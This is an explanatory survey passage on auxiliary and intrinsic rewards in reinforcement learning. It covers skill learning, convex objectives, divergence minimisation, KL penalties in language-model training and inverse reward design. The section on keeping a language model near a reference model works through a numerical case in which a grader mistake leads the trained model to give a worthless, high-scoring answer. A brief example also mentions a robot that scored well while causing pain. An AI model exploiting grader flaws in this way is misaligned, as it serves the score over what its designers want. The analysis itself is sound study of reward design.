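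On ten Atari games known to be difficult for learning agents, Wayfarer's median score after 100 million frames, relative to human scores, was 2.51 times that of a version without options. The mean was only 1.21 times as high, so the size of the benefit depends on how one averages across games. Options that Wayfarer learned in the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge* also worked in rooms it had never seen, where they used ropes and avoided enemies. In *Pitfall!*, its options crossed a deadly puddle and jumped over holes, yet no agent in the comparison scored above zero. An agent can therefore learn impressive skills without making progress on the designer's objective.

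*UpSkill* (2026) applies mutual-information skill learning to language models and connects it with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. Suppose one strategy solves a problem and another doesn't, and a model picks one at random for each attempt. At least one of two attempts will succeed 75% of the time. If two skill labels reliably produce the two strategies, trying each label once will always solve the problem. A single attempt with a random label still succeeds 50% of the time, so the value of the diversity depends on whether the designer counts the best of several answers.

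### Agents that set their own goals

Some researchers build autotelic agents, which invent goals and reward themselves for reaching them. One could object that such an agent has no designer's objective to measure it against, because its purpose is to keep developing and any list of test tasks drawn up in advance would leave out goals nobody had thought of. Barto similarly calls for "growth-oriented systems with open-ended capacities" and says that specific problems do not drive the acquisition of competence.

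Choosing such an agent already expresses an objective, because somebody decides what kinds of goals it can represent, how it selects among them and whether to keep running it. Suppose one agent learns a thousand ways to spin on the spot, while another learns to open doors, climb stairs and carry objects. A designer who prefers the second agent is using a standard other than the number of goals achieved. The optimal reward problem can include that standard even if the standard isn't a task, because the problem's objective can score an agent's whole lifetime, including the order in which skills appear or how varied they become.

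However, a designer can prefer one agent to another without having a complete objective. They may be unable to rank many pairs of lifetimes, or may recognise an interesting skill only after seeing it. Nobody can then automate the search for the best skill reward, because a person has to judge each candidate and that judgement may change as the results come in. A researcher in this position can still run an open-ended agent and learn from it. But to claim that one skill reward is better than another, they have to say what the skills should be good for, or at least which of the resulting agents they prefer.

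## What would a single formal account have to cover?

Claims that one auxiliary reward is better than another depend on somebody's standard, so a single formal account has to include that standard. The ways in which auxiliary rewards help and fail suggest six further requirements. The full list is as follows:

1. State whose objective evaluates the agent. In the MiniGrid experiments, DIAYN came first by coverage and last by return, and nothing about the agents could settle which ranking mattered.
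2. Represent the agent's limits. An agent without limits gains nothing from an auxiliary reward, so an account that assumes one can't explain why designers use these rewards.
3. Allow rewards that depend on history and change during learning. A novelty bonus shrinks as the agent explores. Human feedback changes too. Bahrpeyma describes 2017 work by MacGlashan and others, who showed that trainers tend to reward improvement over the agent's current level, so they may praise an action in a beginner and ignore it in an expert. Pitis's theorem gives another reason, since even two unchanging objectives need history-dependent weights if their discount factors differ.
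4. Cover tasks unknown at training time. An agent may practise skills before its designer has chosen a task, so there is no task reward to compare the skill reward with.
5. Distinguish performance while learning from final performance. Suppose one agent completes 0.2 laps per step from the start, while another completes none for 1,000 steps and then 0.25 per step. The first agent does better over lifetimes shorter than 5,000 steps, and the second does better over longer ones.
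6. Predict effects on learning as well as on optimal policies. A potential of 5 on the television's square and one of 500 both leave the best policy unchanged, but the larger one can waste far more of the agent's time. Theorems about when shaping is safe do not establish that it helps. Among the few results on its benefits, Bahrpeyma cites work by Laud and DeJong in 2003 on the "reward horizon", the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. When this number is small, the learning time depends on the size of a critical region and not on the size of the whole environment.
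7. Allow for a designer's objective that is uncertain or misstated. The simulated robot that scored well at scratching an itch also pressed hard enough to cause severe pain, so its score left out something the designers wanted.

The optimal reward problem and shaping over histories each meet several of these requirements. Three other candidates take different approaches.

### Objectives over state visits

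An ordinary reward gives each visit to a state the same value, however often the agent has been there, but some goals depend on the whole pattern of visits. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, describe a policy by d, the share of its time it spends on each combination of state and action. The agent tries to minimise a function f(d). For an ordinary task, f is minus the average reward, but the designer can choose any convex function, meaning one for which the average of two patterns never scores worse than the average of their scores.

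Suppose an agent begins each episode by choosing the left or the right room and stays there until the episode ends. The designer wants it to use both rooms equally, so the goal is to maximise the entropy

H(d) = −d_L log d_L − d_R log d_R

Suppose an agent chooses between two rooms, and the goal is to maximise the entropy of its choices. The entropy is 0 if the agent always chooses the same room and 0.69 if it chooses each room half of the time. No fixed reward can express this goal. If one room gives more reward, always choosing that room is best. If both give the same reward, every policy is equally good, including always choosing the same room. More generally, every fixed reward has an optimal policy that never chooses at random, but some convex objectives have no such policy.

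Zahavy and colleagues solve the problem by turning it into a game. In each round, a second algorithm looks at the average pattern of visits so far and sets the reward to minus the gradient of f, which is the direction in which f falls fastest. The agent then learns a policy for that reward. For entropy, the reward for a room is −log d, apart from a constant that makes no difference. After seven episodes in the left room and three in the right, the rewards are:

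| Room | Share of time so far | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.7 | 0.36 |
| Right | 0.3 | 1.20 |

The agent goes right for the next four episodes, which makes the shares equal, and they stay close to equal from then on. The reward −log d is one of the novelty bonuses already in use. The game shows that such a bonus can change at every step while the objective behind it stays fixed.

The guarantee applies to the average of the policies, not to the last one. Each policy in this game may visit only one room, so a designer who keeps the last policy could end up with an entropy of 0. The designer has to turn the average visits into a new policy, which here chooses each room half of the time. If both players learn well, the upper bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√K over K rounds, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. The second algorithm also needs d, which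 in practice it has to estimate from samples, and this is difficult in large environments.

The designer's reward fits into the same objective. Suppose the left room earns 1 per step and the right room 0, and the agent maximises this reward plus β times the entropy. The two rooms become equally attractive when

1 − β log d_L = −β log d_R

With β = 1, the agent ends up spending 73% of its time in the left room, and 88% with β = 0.5. It therefore keeps giving up some of the designer's reward however long it trains. If the designer wants exploration only during learning, this is the wrong objective. The framework also covers convex constraints, so the designer could instead require the agent to earn at least 0.9 per step and otherwise maximise entropy. The agent then spends 90% of its time in the left room.

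Skill diversity fits less well. DIAYN maximises the same mutual information function that GAIL, a method for imitating an expert, minimises, and only the minimisation is a convex problem. The gradient still gives DIAYN's usual reward, but the guarantee about averages no longer holds. In the two-room world, one skill can go left every time and the other right, or the two can swap. Both arrangements have the maximum mutual information of 1 bit, but averaging them gives two skills that each use both rooms equally, and the mutual information falls to 0.

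Rewarding an agent for avoiding surprise causes a similar difficulty. If 0.7 of its visits have been to the left room and 0.3 to the right, the reward log d is higher in the left room, so the agent keeps going left. If it had started with more visits to the right room, it would have settled there.

### Task and information in one quantity

Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020), in *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, compare two probability distributions. The actual distribution p describes what the agent observes and does. The target distribution τ describes what it should observe and do. The agent minimises the KL divergence between them:

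KL(p ‖ τ) = Σ p(x) log[p(x)/τ(x)]

To include a task reward, the designer makes the target probability of each observation x proportional to exp(r(x)). Minimising the divergence then amounts to maximising the expected reward plus the entropy of the observations. In the two-room example, rewards of 1 and 0 give target probabilities of 73% and 27%, which matches the result from the convex objective with β = 1. The accounts overlap here because the divergence from a fixed target is a convex function of the agent's visits.

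The formula has no explicit weight, but the scale of the reward acts as one. Multiplying every reward by 10 doesn't change the best policy in ordinary reinforcement learning, but here it raises the target probability for the left room from 73% to 99.995%.

Information terms appear when the distributions also cover the agent's internal variables, z, such as its beliefs about how the environment works. The divergence then has two parts. One measures how far the observations are from the preferred ones. The other, which counts in the agent's favour, is a lower bound on the mutual information between the observations and z. The intrinsic reward that results depends on what z contains:

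| Variable in z | Resulting intrinsic reward |
|---|---|
| Actions, with a target that treats them as unrelated to observations | Entropy of actions |
| Actions, with a target that links them to observations | Empowerment |
| Skill labels | Distinguishable skills |
| Hidden states or the parameters of a model | Information gain |

The same divergence covers perception. The agent can't change past observations, so it can reduce that part of the divergence only by improving its beliefs. Future observations depend on its actions, so it can also act to bring the world into line with its beliefs. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) explains that this is how the same quantity also covers control. The idea comes from active inference, which also expresses an agent's preferences as a probability model.

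Putting everything into one quantity makes it harder to tell what has improved. *Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (2021) points out that the joint divergence is an upper bound on the divergence between actual and desired observations, because it adds a term for beliefs that is never negative. Lowering the joint divergence is a reasonable way to bring about the desired observations, but it can also fall because the agent's beliefs have improved while its observations stayed the same.

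Hafner and colleagues note that the account can also describe any agent whose behaviour has settled, by using that behaviour as the target. For example, an agent that watches television forever minimises its divergence from a target of watching television. The account also doesn't determine which intrinsic reward is best. Rewards for the entropy of observations and for information gain come from the same formula, but the entropy reward keeps the agent at the flickering television, while the information gain reward eventually lets it leave. The paper is conceptual and contains no experiments that might favour one of them.

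### Keeping a language model near a reference model

Developers often use a divergence when they train a language model with reinforcement learning. They subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually a copy of the model from before this stage of training. If π(x) is the probability that the trained model gives answer x, and π_ref(x) is the reference model's probability, the agent reward is

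r(x) − β log[π(x)/π_ref(x)]

On average, the penalty equals β times the KL divergence between the two models. It is an auxiliary reward that depends on the agent's own policy, so it changes throughout training. Hafner and colleagues discuss the general form, KL-regularised control, in which the target combines a reward with a prior. Here the best policy is

π*(x) ∝ π_ref(x)·exp(r(x)/β)

Suppose there are three possible answers. An ordinary answer earns 0 and a good one earns 1. A worthless answer earns 3 because of a mistake in the grader. The best policy depends on β as follows:

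| | Ordinary answer | Good answer | Worthless answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 79.9% | 20.0% | 0.1% |
| β = 1 | 58.6% | 39.9% | 1.5% |
| β = 0.5 | 29.8% | 55.1% | 15.1% |
| β = 0.2 | 0.02% | 0.9% | 99.1% |

The model would always give the worthless answer without the penalty, and would hardly change from the reference model if the penalty were very large. A designer who wants as many good answers as possible should choose a β of about 0.5.

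The divergence can't provide this advice, because in each of the last three rows the model matches its target exactly and the divergence is 0. To choose between the rows, the designer has to count good answers, which the target doesn't include. The designer may also value closeness to the reference model in itself, for example because it keeps the model's writing varied. A single target doesn't distinguish this from using the penalty only to protect against the grader's mistakes.

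### Rewards that change during training

Bahrpeyma's preprint, from August 2026, classifies changing rewards by how they relate to the task reward. There are four classes:

- Additive shaping adds a changing term to the task reward, as a count-based bonus does.
- Replacement uses a different reward instead of the task reward. Examples are the reward code that GPT-4 writes in *Eureka* and reward models that developers retrain on human preferences.
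- Redistribution moves an episode's reward to other steps, while relabelling scores old experience as if the agent had been pursuing a different goal.
- Guidance outside the reward changes something else, such as how the agent selects actions or the order in which it meets tasks.

The theorems about potentials apply directly only to additive shaping, so a method from another class needs its own proof. For example, when a learned reward is used instead of a task reward, there may be no original task reward whose best policies it could preserve.

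A separate scale ranks the evidence that a method is safe:

| Strongest result | Example |
|---|---|
| Preserves the best policies exactly | Potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM) |
| Recovers them in the limit | Prior beliefs about rewards whose influence fades with experience |
| Another formal result | Potentials over histories in ordinary reinforcement learning |
| No such proof, but task performance guides the choice of reward | Zheng and colleagues' learned intrinsic rewards |
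| Experiments only | Count-based bonuses, random network distillation |

Of the 21 additive methods that Bahrpeyma counts, six use measured task performance to choose or revise the auxiliary reward, and none of these six preserves the best policies exactly. Bahrpeyma's selection is not exhaustive, and he does not claim that a method cannot do both. A designer could do both by searching only among potentials, as Sorg did in his mazes, and keeping the one that gives the best measured return.

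Bahrpeyma also distinguishes two ways to recalculate the rewards for stored experience after the potential has changed. Suppose the first square of the ring had a potential of 5 when the agent visited it, so the rewards for arriving and leaving cancelled out, and the potential has since fallen to 3. With γ = 0.9, the recalculated rewards are:

| Recalculation | Arriving | Leaving, after discounting | Total |
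|---|---|---|---|
| New potential for arriving and leaving | 2.7 | −2.7 | 0 |
| New potential for arriving, old one for leaving | 2.7 | −4.5 | −1.8 |

The mixed calculation makes the visit look 1.8 worse than it was and breaks the guarantee. The consistent calculation keeps the guarantee for the current potential, but the agent has to solve a slightly different problem each time the potential changes. The theorems do not establish how well a neural network handles these changes. Fading out a potential-based reward by multiplying it by a shrinking weight can cause the same mismatch, unless the designer makes the weight part of the potential.

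A single account would also have to cover what the potential depends on. If it depends on time or visit counts, the designer can treat these as part of the state, and the guarantee holds for the enlarged problem. If it depends on the weights of the agent's network, the enlarged state has to include the learning agent itself. Bahrpeyma warns that invariance in that larger problem does not imply invariance in the original one.

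A published guarantee can also be wrong. In 2015, Harutyunyan and others proposed a way to turn any advice into a changing potential and claimed that it preserved the best policies. Behboudian and others later showed that the method could change the best policies, and that correcting it removed much of its benefit in their tests. Their alternative leaves the reward unchanged and lets the advice directly influence the agent's choice of actions, with that influence fading to zero.

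### The stated reward as evidence

None of these accounts explains how an agent could allow for a mistake in the objective itself. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward that a designer writes down as evidence about what the designer wants. Singh and colleagues had studied limited agents whose designers know the right objective, whereas this paper studies limited designers, who may by mistake state a reward that differs from the true objective.

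The method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind during training. If r̃ is the stated reward and u is a possible true objective, then

P(r̃ | u) ∝ exp(k·V(r̃, u))

V(r̃, u) is the average score, according to u, of the behaviour that r̃ produces in training. The number k measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. At k = 0, the stated reward provides no evidence about u. The agent uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each u. For this it needs to know which other rewards the designer could have stated, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) lists these among the things its method takes as known.

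Suppose a designer trains a robot to cross dirt and grass, and can tell it either to avoid grass or to ignore it. If the designer wants the grass protected, avoiding it scores 1 and ignoring it scores 0. If the designer only wants a short route, the scores are reversed. With k = 2, the designer tells the robot to avoid grass with probability 0.88 in the first case and 0.12 in the second. A robot that initially gave the two goals equal probability would, after receiving that instruction, assign a probability of 0.88 to the designer wanting the grass protected.

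The robot then encounters lava, which was not present in training. The stated reward has no penalty for lava, but it would have produced the same training behaviour whether or not the designer wanted the robot to avoid lava. If the robot assigned equal probability to these two possibilities beforehand, it still does. A robot that took the reward literally would drive across the lava whenever that route was shorter, while one that plans for the worst plausible objective would go around it.

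Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in simulated grids where only the test maps contained lava, which covered 5% of the squares. Their robot avoided the lava more reliably than one that followed the stated reward literally. The method also helped when the robot had no lava detector and worked from 50 raw measurements per square. It worked less well when the designer's reward depended on a terrain classifier. The method then had to find a reward on the raw measurements that matched behaviour planned from the classifier's output, and work out how uncertain that reward was.

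This caution conflicts with curiosity. A robot that plans for the worst case avoids everything unfamiliar, including things the designer would like, whereas a novelty bonus sends it towards unfamiliar things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this limitation and suggest that the robot ask the designer more questions. They also assume a simple pattern of errors, while real designers may make the same mistake repeatedly. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) gives the agent more evidence by asking the designer for a separate reward in each of several environments and combining those rewards.

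Auxiliary rewards complicate the inference because a designer may deliberately state a reward that differs from the true objective. The worm forager had a faulty model, so it needed a large bonus for actions it had not taken recently. If the method's model of the forager includes this fault, the bonus makes sense for a designer who cares only about worms. If the method assumes a nearly optimal forager, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do in their experiments, the bonus becomes evidence that the designer values novelty. Inferring the objective therefore requires an accurate description of the agent's limits.

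Averaging the fitness function over the possible objectives would add this uncertainty to the optimal reward problem, but the average is just another objective. If the penalty for lava is equally likely to be 0 or 100, the agent behaves exactly as if it were certain that the penalty was 50. The uncertainty makes a difference only if the agent can learn more about the objective or the designer wants it to be cautious.

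### How the accounts compare

Inverse reward design addresses only the last requirement. The table compares the five broader accounts:

| Requirement | Optimal reward problem | Shaping over histories | Convex objectives | Divergence minimisation | Bahrpeyma's classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose objective evaluates the agent | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| The agent's limits | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
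| Rewards that depend on history and change | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Tasks unknown at training time | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Learning and final performance | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Effects on learning | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Uncertain or misstated objective | No | No | No | Partly | No |

The optimal reward problem separates the designer's objective from the agent's reward, accepts the agent's limitations as given, and allows any part of the agent's lifetime to be scored. Its candidate rewards may depend on the whole history. It covers unknown tasks only if the designer can assign a probability to each one. Its main weakness is that it can't predict a reward's effect, which has to be measured by running the agent. It also assumes that the designer's objective is correct.

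Shaping over histories also uses the designer's reward to evaluate the agent, and its potentials can change with everything the agent learns. Its theorem about learning algorithms counts the reward earned while learning, and its theorem about policies concerns the eventual result. It represents ignorance well, but not a forager that can't use what it has seen. The prior has to include unknown tasks. The value of information helps predict which bonuses will be useful, but not how much faster the agent will learn. The account can't be used to question the designer's reward.

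An account based on convex objectives separates the designer's fixed objective from the changing reward that serves it, but if the objective includes entropy, the account doesn't establish whether the designer wants entropy for its own sake. The reward can change only in response to how often the agent visits each state, so it can't depend on the order of events. The guarantee allows for the extra error from a weak learner, but the account includes no search for a reward that would compensate for the weakness. Maximising entropy can prepare an agent for unknown tasks, though entropy doesn't measure how well the agent will do on them. The limit on the error after K rounds applies to an average over training and doesn't separate early performance from late. The account also assumes that the objective function f is correct.

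Divergence minimisation merges the designer's objective with everything else in the target, which recreates the confusion that Sorg identified. It does allow information rewards that depend on the agent's past observations, and it represents the limits of the agent's model, but not the limits of its planning. Like convex objectives, it can reward general exploration when there is no task. It separates past from future observations but does not score the agent's performance in either period, and it does not predict how fast the agent learns. A reference model gives some protection against a mistaken reward if the reference model itself behaves acceptably.

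Bahrpeyma classifies changing rewards and always specifies a standard outside the auxiliary reward. He considers complications such as neural networks and stored experience but gives no general model of an agent's limitations. He distinguishes exact guarantees from those that hold only in the limit, but neither kind describes performance during learning. The classification does not cover how to prepare for unknown tasks, predict learning speed or infer what the designer really wants.

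### Comparing rewards and choosing them

The accounts also compare different things. The optimal reward problem ranks any list of rewards for a given agent, set of environments and objective, but someone has to propose the list. Bahrpeyma's classification compares guarantees, and a method with a strong guarantee may still learn slowly.

In all three approaches, the quality of the reward depends on what the designer chooses. With a convex objective, the designer chooses f, and its gradient gives the reward for every state at every stage of training. Shaping over histories specifies the form of a safe reward, but the designer has to choose the potential. Divergence minimisation yields a reward once the designer has chosen the target and the internal variables.

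On the ring, for example, maximising the entropy of the agent's visits to the four squares leads to rewards that keep it walking, because walking visits every square equally often. Walking is best for a designer who wants laps and worst for one who wants the agent to stay still. A designer could find this difference by solving the optimal reward problem, but would not get the idea of using entropy as a reward from it.
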